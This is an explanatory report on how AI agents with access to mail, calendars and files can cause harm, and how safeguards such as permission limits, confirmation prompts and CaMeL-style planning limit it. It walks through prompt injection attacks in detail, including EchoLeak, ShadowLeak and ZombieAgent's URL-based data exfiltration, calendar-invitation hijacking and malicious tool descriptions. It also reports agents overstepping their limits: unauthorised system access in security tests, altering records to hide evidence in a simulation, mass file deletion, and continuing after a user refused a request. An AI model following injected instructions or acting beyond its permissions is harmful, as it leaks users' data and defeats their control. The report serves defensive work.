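News reports describe a few failures but not the total number of sessions, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Sottiaux's "handful of reports" could come from thousands of Codex sessions or from millions. The reported failures aren't typical either. Yue's story spread partly because of her job, and the story of the deleted files drew over 1,400 replies partly because the agent had written "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." Smaller errors, such as an agent moving a meeting to the wrong week without telling anyone, don't make the news, and the calendar's owner may never learn why nobody attended.

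Anthropic has published one count that includes a total, though for a different kind of harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the fourth among tests that this search had missed. It then scanned a far larger collection and found nothing else as serious.

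| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents found | One incident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the large scan | 481 million | 4 | 120 million |
| Those flagged for closer review | 9.2 million | 4 | 2.3 million |
| Security tests in the first search | 141,000 | 3 | 47,000 |

The highest of these rates is about 2,500 times the lowest. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so the first row makes the risk look much too small. None of the rows applies to office work. In all four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, and it ran without the released models' cyber safeguards.

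Simulations look more like measurements because the number of runs is known. Lynch and colleagues ran the Marcus scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted how often the model altered company records in a way that could hide evidence against him. GPT-5.5 did so in 13 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 is wide, from 43% to 82%, and Sonnet's result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

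Even with more runs, these figures wouldn't measure how often models fail in real use. Lynch and colleagues looked for failures and adjusted the scenario until they found them, working mostly with two models. A model's low score may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario in which it would fail. Some models may also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test.

Ordinary benchmarks have the opposite weakness. Their tasks are closer to everyday work, but their scores don't measure harm. An agent can fail harmlessly by giving up, or pass despite doing damage that the verifier doesn't check for. To measure harm, a verifier would have to compare the whole mailbox, calendar and disk before and after each task and look for anything that changed without a reason.

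Such a study would also have to be large. If an agent completes $n$ independent tasks without doing any harm, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Completing 300 tasks without a harmful action therefore rules out only rates above 1%. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 such tasks, and even that rate might be too high for some users. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day gives it 7,300 a year. At a rate of one harmful action per 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one that year is about 52%.

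## How can a message or document make an agent act against its user?

Nobody was trying to misuse the agents in the previous section's incidents. Email makes misuse easy to attempt, because an agent that reads a user's messages also reads what strangers send. Prompt injection is text, placed in content an agent reads, that causes the agent to follow instructions from someone other than its user. The attacker only needs a way to get text to the model, which can be done without a password or access to the user's computer.

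### One stream of text

When a user asks for a summary of an email, the harness puts the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the email in one prompt. Markers label the parts, but the model processes everything as a single sequence of tokens. Traditional software, by contrast, keeps code separate from the user's data, as Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) points out. For example, a mail program displays a message's text and never treats it as commands.

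In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack with the same underlying problem. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent this by sending the commands and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives both in a single input. Training can make the model far more likely to follow the user's instructions than those in an email, but this is a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

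OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for injections that work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the aim is to make the models more resistant to malicious instructions while still able to complete legitimate tasks. Preserving that ability is difficult because users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document. In the expense-claim task from OSWorld 2.0, the agent had to follow a PDF guide and react to an email that arrived while it was working. An agent that ignored every instruction it read would fail that task, but if it followed all of them, anyone who could email it could control it. The model therefore has to judge whether the user would want a particular instruction followed.

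The user is normally the victim of prompt injection, whereas in jailbreaking the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer forbids.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
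- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data to the attacker

An email assistant normally has all three. The inbox is private, anyone who knows the address can add to it, and the assistant can send messages. In Willison's example, a stranger asks the assistant by email to forward the user's password reset messages and then delete them. The previous section described what an attacker could do with those messages.

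An agent can meet the third condition without sending a message. Every request for a web page or an image includes an address, which the owner of the website can record. If an agent requests an image from the attacker's site with the title of a private meeting added to the end of the address, the attacker gets the title. Removing the send_email tool doesn't prevent this. Google's Gmail tools for MCP could draft mail but not send it, yet an agent that also had a tool for fetching web pages could still leak what it read.

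MCP makes the combination more likely because people connect servers from different sources, and each may look harmless alone. A server for private notes meets the first condition, and a web search server can meet the other two. GitHub's official MCP server once met all three by itself. It could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes where an attacker could read them.

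These conditions apply to theft. An attacker who only wants to cause damage needs fewer of them, since an agent that can read email from strangers and delete files can do harm without sending anything out.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an organisation's email and documents. In 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way to extract that data with an email and called it EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it in its subtitle as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. A zero-click exploit works without the victim clicking on anything.

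*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into four parts. The attacker sent an email containing instructions. Copilot had access to the organisation's other content. When the email entered its context, the model followed the instructions and retrieved data from outside the email. It then encoded the data in a request that the attacker could observe, much as in the image example above. Each part is a normal feature of an office assistant, so none looks like a fault on its own.

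Microsoft rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's vulnerability database lists it at 7.5 (high). Microsoft fixed the problem in its own hosted service and reported no known use of it against customers. Aim Security showed that the EchoLeak attack worked on a real product, but only in a controlled demonstration.

### The calendar invitation

*Invitation Is All You Need!*, published in August 2025, attacked assistants based on Google's Gemini. The attacker shared an email, a calendar event or a Google Docs file with the victim. Most of the attacks then relied on a request the user makes often, such as asking the assistant to read out new emails. The paper estimates that a graduate with a laptop could prepare such an attack in under a day, knowing only the victim's email address.

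*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) traces one of the demonstrations step by step:

1. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in the event's title.
2. The user asked about upcoming events, so the assistant retrieved the title along with the rest of the calendar.
3. The instructions had the assistant wait until the user typed a common, polite reply.
4. The assistant then opened a link to a video call, which streamed video of the victim.

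The delay presumably made the last action look like a response to the user's own words. The invitation also stayed in the calendar, so it could take effect whenever the user later asked about their events, though it didn't work every time.

This attack relied on the ability to open a link on the user's phone. It didn't need the contents of the inbox or a tool for sending messages, and a filter that only looked for stolen text in outgoing messages would have missed it. As with EchoLeak, the published evidence is a demonstration by researchers on a real product, which shows that the attack was practical but gives no number of victims.

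### Closing one exit at a time

Vendors have fixed almost all the attacks of this kind that Willison has collected, usually by blocking the route the data took. The history of ChatGPT's Gmail connection shows the weakness of this approach. Researchers reported an attack called ShadowLeak in June 2025. A single email could make ChatGPT's research agent find private details in the inbox, add them to a web address, and then request that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might see no trace of it on its own network. OpenAI fixed this in early August and stopped ChatGPT from changing the web addresses it was given.

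Zvika Babo of the security company Radware then found a way around the fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the new email contained a set of complete web addresses, each standing for one character. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the matching addresses in order, without changing them. Babo reported the attack, ZombieAgent, in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

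In a 2026 case, data could leave ChatGPT's containers through an internal service rather than the internet. ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers, which can't communicate with each other or go online directly, but they could all reach this service to install software. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports Check Point researchers' finding that a container could attach text to items in the service, and that a container belonging to a different account could read that text.

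The attacker had to give the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that directed ChatGPT to the service. ChatGPT followed further instructions it found there and left the results in the same place, while answering the victim's question as usual. In Check Point's demonstration, it took data from a connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session within a single reply. Isolating the containers protects against many other failures, but the isolation had a gap that an attacker could exploit only by getting the agent to use it. OpenAI confirmed that it has closed this gap.

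### Other ways in

Email is the easiest entry point because it is open to everybody. The table compares it with the others.

| Entry point | Who can put instructions there | Why the user may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Email or chat message | Anyone with the user's address | The agent may read messages that the user never opens |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone with the user's address | The event stays in the calendar until someone removes it |
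| Shared file | Anyone who can share a file with the user | A long document has plenty of room for a hidden passage |
| Web page | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post a comment | The agent may choose the page itself |
| Text on the screen | Whoever controls any visible window, advert or notification | The text need not be part of the task |
| Tool description | The developer of a connected server | Most users never see the descriptions |

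Tool descriptions are harder for an attacker to exploit, because the user first has to connect the attacker's server. But once it is connected, the host puts its tool descriptions in the prompt before the agent starts a task, and the model treats them as guidance on how to behave. A malicious description can therefore influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. The server's developer can also change the description after the user has approved the connection.

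MCP servers normally don't see the conversation, but a malicious server can use a tool description to instruct the model to copy part of the conversation into a call's arguments. The resulting call fits the tool's schema and goes to a server the user approved. A host can reduce this risk by showing users the descriptions, and any later changes to them, before the model reads them.

Instructions can also come from other agents. OpenAI tested this with a simulated message board whose posts urged the agent to disclose private information or approve improper access. The agent had an ordinary browsing task and no reason to use the board. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of the runs, and OpenAI recorded it following the improper instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed none of them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the GPT-5.6 Sol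 figures are weak evidence of how often it happens in normal use.

### Screens and APIs

An agent that reads email through an API gets the full text of a message, including any part the sender has hidden from people. The ShadowLeak emails hid text by making it white on a white background or microscopically small. These tricks work less well against an agent that works from screenshots, because it mostly sees what a person would see. However, a screenshot may show the user's own notes and a stranger's message in the same image, whereas the harness can label an API result as coming from a particular email.

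Once an injection succeeds, a screen agent usually has more ways to do damage than an agent that calls specific tools. Anthropic says a browser agent can go to any address, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. It can do all of this in any account the user is logged in to in that browser. The harness can check the recipient in a send_email call, but a request to click a point on the screen doesn't include a recipient.

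In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8% of first attempts succeeded in a system with a GUI and no additional safeguards. The coding environment also gave the model fewer options, so the interface may not explain the whole difference. Newer models have much lower rates. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios.

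### How often attacks succeed now

One of the two kinds of rate that companies report is the share of individual attacks that succeed. On OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in other content, 0.21% of attacks against GPT-6 Astra succeeded. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, from August, was 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

The other kind of benchmark gives the attacker several attempts at each scenario and counts a single success as a breach. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, runs the best-known one. Its scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use, and the attacker's goals include stealing data, destroying it and making unauthorised payments. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions.

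In December 2026, Gray Swan also launched a public tracker that it says it funds and controls. The table combines tracker figures reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* with figures Anthropic and OpenAI published for their own models.

| Model | Published by | Breached within 15 attempts (%) |
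|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | 2.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | OpenAI | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan | 64.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | 94.3 |

Different publishers may not have used identical sets of attacks, so small differences between their rows mean little. The best models may also have improved since these tests. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark.

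The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is too large to be an effect of the test set. Kimi and Nemotron are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, possibly with no protection apart from what the developer trained into them. The Android Authority reporter ran a small open model on a Raspberry Pi, connected it through OpenClaw to a throwaway Gmail account, and had it summarise unread mail every five minutes. Incoming email therefore reached the model without the user doing anything, and the reporter managed to compromise the computer.

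### What repeated attempts add

A low rate per attack can still mean a high risk for someone whom attackers target again and again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this gives about 63%.

The assumption of independence rarely holds. Attempts on the same agent face the same model, tools and safeguards, so if 20 similar messages have failed, the next one will probably fail too. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because a tenth of the scenarios have a rate of 10% and the rest can't be breached. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker has breached about 10% of the scenarios, not the 63% that the formula predicts from the average rate. Repeated attempts breach fewer scenarios than predicted whenever some scenarios are harder than others.

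The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this pattern. The attacker's success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. Some scenarios evidently resisted every attempt, and the safeguards increased their number.

Rates from one test also can't be converted into rates for another. The formula, applied to OpenAI's internal results, predicts that 15 attempts would breach GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% of scenarios and GPT-6 Astra in 3%. The rates on Gray Swan's benchmark were 27.0% and 8.5%. The prediction is too high for Sol and too low for Astra because the two tests use different attacks.

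An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better than the formula predicts. Someone with an account on the same service can test messages on their own agent until one works reliably, then send only that one to the victim. The average success rate of the discarded messages therefore doesn't affect the attack's chance of success.

Attackers can also send one message to many people. If it reaches 10,000 agents and works on 1% of them, the attacker can expect 100 breaches. The risk grows as more people connect their accounts to agents. A 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 27% to their calendars.

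### How much the low rates prove

Some developers think the problem is now largely under control for the best models. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who was more excited by Opus 5's resistance to injection than by its other test results and called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, and its internal failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% within months.

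But these results depend on who is attacking. When OpenAI compared attackers on GPT-5.1, human testers found a successful injection in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red found one in 84%. With only the human results, the model would have looked fairly safe. Defences that companies add around a model have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers could get past several published defences, including filters designed to detect injections, by adapting to them.

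By the rule in the previous section, finding no breaches in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 2.3%, and that limit applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test. In July 2026, the month Cherny praised Opus 5, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The targets included Claude's extension for Chrome and agents' memory, where an injected instruction can remain after the conversation that introduced it ends.

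A filter can fail by detecting an attack too late, as well as by missing it. The agent Manus recognises many injections and warns its owner, but researchers at Salt Labs disguised an injection in an email so that Manus ran code from the email before giving the warning. The developer has since fixed this.

Vendors of prompt injection filters often advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks. Willison argues that this is "very much a failing grade" in web application security, because attackers keep trying until an attack gets through. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

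The two positions disagree less about the measurements than about what counts as safe enough. An ordinary malicious email will now usually fail against one of the best models. That is an improvement over early 2026, and it may be enough for an agent that sorts newsletters. A company whose agent can read its contracts is much less protected, because an attacker would have good reason to spend weeks on a single message.

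There is little evidence about attacks outside research. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks, and *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. These attempts don't show that any data was stolen, and Microsoft knew of no victims of EchoLeak. However, a victim of an attack like ShadowLeak could easily remain unaware of it, because the agent answers normally and the data leaves from the AI company's servers. The small number of known victims is therefore weak evidence that attacks are failing. Some developers restrict what an agent can do after reading untrusted text, rather than relying on the model to recognise an injection.

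## Which permissions and safeguards limit the damage?

The agent working in Summer Yue's inbox was told to wait, but that instruction was text in the model's context, so it could get lost or have no effect. A mail service that blocks deletions does so regardless of what remains in the model's context or whose instructions the model follows. Most of the safeguards below also rely on software outside the model.

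### Limits on access

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. Anthropic's *Gmail* lists separate connector tools for searching, labelling, drafting, replying, forwarding, sending and creating filters. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that users can set tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Block". To sort mail, Claude needs only the tools that search, read and label. If the user blocks the rest, Claude can't write to anyone through the connector, even if it misunderstands a request or is misled by an injection. It can still hide an urgent message under the wrong label. Blocking filter creation as well as sending is worthwhile because a filter keeps handling new mail after the agent has stopped.

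By default, the reading tools run without approval, and the other tools require it. This protects against unwanted changes, but it doesn't keep private mail out of the model's context.

It also matters which company enforces the limit. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Google's sign-in page for the connector mentions permission to send email. Google would therefore presumably accept a message sent with the connector's credential even if the user had set the sending tool to "Block", because Anthropic's software enforces that setting. If the credential were read-only, Google itself would reject the message.

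Giving the agent a separate account narrows its access further. If a user shares one calendar with that account and forwards it only mail about meetings, the agent can't read old contracts or password reset messages. But the user has to maintain a forwarding rule that will miss some messages, and colleagues get invitations from an unfamiliar address.

Passwords and tokens don't need to enter the model's context either, as MCP's login process shows. OpenAI advises developers to run model-written code in a separate environment from the program that holds the API credentials. It also recommends starting a local browser with no environment variables, since these often contain keys. An injection can't make the model reveal a key that was never in its context, but it can still make the model request a harmful action, which the harness may carry out using that key.

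### Why a logged-in screen gives wider access

An access token's scopes limit what an agent can do, but a browser session normally just identifies the user. A mail service, for example, can't distinguish an agent clicking "Delete" from the user clicking it, so the agent can do anything the user is allowed to do.

The harness can't easily make up for this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click might log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at its coordinates.

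Products restrict which programs and folders an agent can use. Codex asks before it uses an app on the user's computer, and users can later remove apps from its "Always allow" list. Infobae's *Gemini de Google ya puede manejar una Mac* (2026) reports that Gemini sees only the folders the user connects, and that Google warns against connecting public cloud folders because Gemini might share data there. These limits can keep an agent away from tax records, but an agent allowed to use the mail app can use every function in it. For finer control, the user can log the agent in to an account with fewer rights, such as one that can view a shared calendar but not change it.

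A single setting can also remove most of these limits. ITPro's *New Google Gemini setting could give AI tool broad access* describes an unreleased option that would let Gemini read and delete files anywhere on a Mac. Gemini could also act through Mail or Messages without asking each time, but it would still ask before purchases and a few other actions. Apple plans to require more explicit consent before any app gets full disk access on a Mac.

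### Limits on the environment

A developer can protect the user's files by running the agent in a virtual machine or container. In one OpenAI example, the container can't reach outside sites, the host's network or other containers, and it loses its files when it stops. If the script that followed links into a developer's live project had run in a container with only a copy of the project, it would have destroyed only the copy.

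Isolation does much less for email, because the messages are on the mail service's servers. An agent logged in to the mailbox from a virtual machine can send or trash messages as easily as it could from the user's laptop.

OpenAI and Google both recommend an allow list, which names the sites an agent may visit and blocks all others. If the list contains only the mail and calendar sites, an injection can't make the browser send data to the attacker's website. But the attacker's message still arrives through the mail site, and the agent can still email data out.

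OpenAI also recommends limiting an agent's steps, time or cost. These limits end loops like the 27-minute one described earlier, but they do little against fast damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one call, and the script that deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds would have deleted about 16,000 of them within a 30-second limit. OpenAI warns that the 30-second timeout in its sample code only limits how long the calling program waits, so a script could keep running unless the execution environment has its own limit.

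A cap on the number of changes is more useful here because it limits the damage however fast the agent works. For example, a tool could be allowed to trash at most 20 messages per run.

### Confirmation before an action

OpenAI and Google both publish lists of actions that need the user's consent. The table compares OpenAI's rules with Google's sample instructions for developers.

| Action | OpenAI | Google |
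|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Ask each time | Write it, then ask before clicking "Send" |
| Make a purchase | Ask each time | Prepare it, then ask before the final click |
| Log in to a site | No need to ask if the user's request allowed it | Ask |
| Upload a file | No need to ask if the user's request allowed it | Ask before sharing it with a third party |
| Solve a CAPTCHA (a test to keep out bots) | Ask each time | Don't attempt it; ask the user |

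OpenAI also requires the user to take over for the last step of a password change. Google is stricter about logins and shared files, so its agents would interrupt the user more often.

Both companies advise agents to do the safe work first and ask just before the risky step. The user can then check a finished email instead of a vague plan. For sensitive data, OpenAI advises agents to ask earlier, before typing it into a form, because a website can record text before anyone clicks "Submit".

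Google's sample rules are instructions to the model, so they work only if the model follows them. Google also runs a safety system that can block an action or mark it as needing confirmation, and the developer's program has to act on that decision. Developers can switch off the system's checks for some categories of action, such as changes to files, but it may still require confirmation. OpenAI wants the application and its environment to enforce consent, and says "The model's request to act is not user permission."

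Claude's Gmail connector asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards a message. On company plans, the account's owners decide whether employees can turn this off, according to Anthropic.

Requiring confirmation through the harness would have protected Yue's inbox, because the harness keeps the rule outside the context, where compaction can't remove it. But confirmation protects the user only if the request shows what is wrong with the action and the user reads it.

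### Do people read the requests?

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for email, calendar and travel. The assistant attempted 11 actions that were part of the task and seven that went beyond it, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

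Participants in one group decided on every action themselves. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked every time | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
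|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Unrequested actions blocked (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Approval rate when asked about them (%) | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |

People who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the actions the task needed and 40.3% of those it didn't. The two rates would have been the same if they had approved purely by habit, so they must have read at least some of the requests. They spent about eight seconds on each. The unneeded actions included a phone call to confirm the flight, which most of them approved and many users might consider helpful. Excluding that call, the approval rate for unneeded actions was 32%.

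The model reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Better detection therefore didn't help much, because people still made the final decision.

Standing rules did worst because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to them each time. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. Yan's design can't show why they approved more. Some later recruits also went only into this group, so assignment to groups wasn't fully random.

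The study took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or mail, so it can't measure fatigue over months of use. Evidence from everyday use is less systematic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows everything inside that script. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often approval works.

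*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued another way. A refusal therefore has to block the outcome, such as sending a file, not just one command that would achieve it.

All this favours a small number of approval requests, each showing its full effect. By default, Claude's Gmail connector asks for approval to create a label as well as to send an email, so users get used to approving things that don't matter. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks* sensibly recommends leaving approval on for sending. Engadget also suggests relaxing the settings once users are happy with the quality and tone of Claude's replies, but good replies to colleagues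 are no evidence that Claude will resist a prompt injection.

### Undoing a mistake and stopping the agent

Some safeguards make an agent's mistakes easier to reverse. Claude's connector can move email to the trash but can't delete it permanently, according to Engadget, so the user has Gmail's 30 days to recover it. Gemini makes temporary copies of files on a Mac, which give the user at most a day to restore them. Gemini is designed to ask first, but it can delete files permanently or share them, according to a Google help page cited by Infobae. If Gemini shares a file, a backup can't undo that.

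Developers can use logs to find out what happened. Google recommends recording the prompts, the screenshots, the actions the model suggested, the safety system's decisions and the actions the program carried out. Comparing the suggested actions with the executed ones is particularly useful because the model's own account may be wrong. The logs also contain everything that was on the screen, so the developer has to protect them as carefully as the mailbox itself. Someone also has to check them. Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police only by rereading old transcripts.

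A stop control should work outside the conversation, because an agent may not read or obey a message telling it to stop. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* says users can watch each step and pause at any time. According to OpenAI, Codex can work on a Mac after the screen has locked, but if someone touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again and can't unlock it until the user has unlocked it.

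Users can also disconnect Claude in their Google account settings. Google should then reject further requests from Claude, even if the agent is still running. This wouldn't stop a script that is already deleting local files. To stop the script, the user has to end the process or shut down the machine.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) restructures the agent so that text in an email can't add steps to its plan. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and another read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

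Suppose a user asks an agent to move the budget meeting to the time Ana suggests in her latest email, and to let her know. The plan might look like this, with invented tools:

```python
mail = get_latest_email(sender="ana@example.com")
start = query_ai_assistant(
    f"What time does the sender suggest? {mail}", Time)
move_event("budget meeting", start)
send_email("ana@example.com", f"The meeting is now at {start}.")
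```

1. The privileged model writes this plan from the user's request alone. It never sees the email.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a time. It has no tools, so if the email contains instructions to forward the inbox, it has no way to carry them out.
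4. The interpreter stores the time with the email's tags, so the time still counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written in Python checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. Here, the address comes from the user, and Ana may read the contents of her own email, so a sensible rule allows the message.

The separation is needed to protect the sequence of steps, and the tags are needed to protect the data that passes through them. If the plan had taken the recipient's address from the email, an attacker could have replaced the address without adding a step. A rule that accepts only trusted addresses would stop this.

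CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of tasks with provable security on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with injection attacks. An agent without defences completed 84%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences: limiting the agent to the tools the task needs, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

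The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid. An email can still contain a false meeting time, and CaMeL will move the meeting to that time. The privileged model can also misinterpret the request and write a bad plan. CaMeL can't properly handle a request such as "do what Ana asks in her email", because the steps are in untrusted text.

### Later work on CaMeL

Data can also leak through a plan's decisions. Suppose a plan sends a colleague "Please call me" only if an email mentions a lawsuit. The message contains no private text, but its arrival reveals that the email mentioned a lawsuit. With 20 such yes-or-no decisions, a plan could reveal a six-digit login code, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than the million possible codes. An attacker can't add these decisions to the plan, so the danger depends on which ones the privileged model writes.

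*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show that, for one plan, tags prevent every forbidden message, however the quarantined model behaves. It also shows that tags that follow only data aren't enough for every plan, because some plans make decisions based on untrusted answers. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values affected by a decision. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines leaks from branches of a plan that don't run, and criticises CaMeL for making the division into two models such a rigid part of its design.

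CaMeL also checks each rule only when the plan reaches the call. It could move the meeting and then refuse to send the message, leaving the job half done. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the whole plan before any tool runs, using rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every possible path", and "tainted" means the value depends on untrusted data. If a plan breaks a rule, the system shows the privileged model the path that breaks it and prompts it to repair the plan. The check allows for a loop running any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

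Protecting agents that use screens is harder, because the planner can't look at the screen without reading untrusted text. Foerster and colleagues had a model write the complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

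Even then, an attacker could choose which of the plan's branches the agent followed. In one attack, an advert contained a fake cookie banner. The plan already included closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's rules about data, because they can't be applied to a click without information about what is under it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

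In October 2025, Meta proposed a simpler rule for designing agents, based partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person's approval.

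Willison welcomed the rule but objected to treating every pair as safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things can already do harm. The rule's wording partly covers this case, since a system where changes cause serious harm arguably counts as sensitive.

The rule is hard to apply to email. On a strict reading, even a mail sorter has all three properties, because adding a label changes something. It would then need supervision, and the people supervising it may approve harmful requests. Splitting the work into separate sessions helps only if no injected text passes between them, for example through the agent's memory. The rule is also meant to protect against attackers, and an agent with just two of the properties can still delete files by mistake.

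### Safeguards for a mail and calendar assistant

The table shows how the owner of an assistant that sorts a user's mail and schedules meetings could combine these safeguards, and the drawbacks of each.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only for reading, labelling, drafting, sending and one calendar | New filters and permanent deletion | Help with other jobs, such as clearing storage |
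| Connectors but no browser | Use of other logged-in accounts, and leaks through web addresses | Booking rooms or trains on websites |
| Only free and busy times from the calendar | Injections in event titles | Decisions based on what a meeting is about |
| Approval for messages and invitations, but not labels | Messages that the user hasn't seen | Replies while the user is asleep |
| At most 20 changes per run | Mass mislabelling | Fast clean-ups: 10,000 messages take 500 runs |
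| A log that the user checks weekly | Errors that stay hidden for months | A few minutes a week |
| A CaMeL-style plan | Extra steps that an email asks for | Requests such as "do what this email says" |

The user can set up some of these safeguards in a product's settings, but a developer has to build the CaMeL-style plan and probably the cap on changes. For most people, narrow tools and approval for outgoing messages are the best place to start, because they prevent serious harm with little trouble. Someone with confidential contracts in the inbox has more reason to add the rest.

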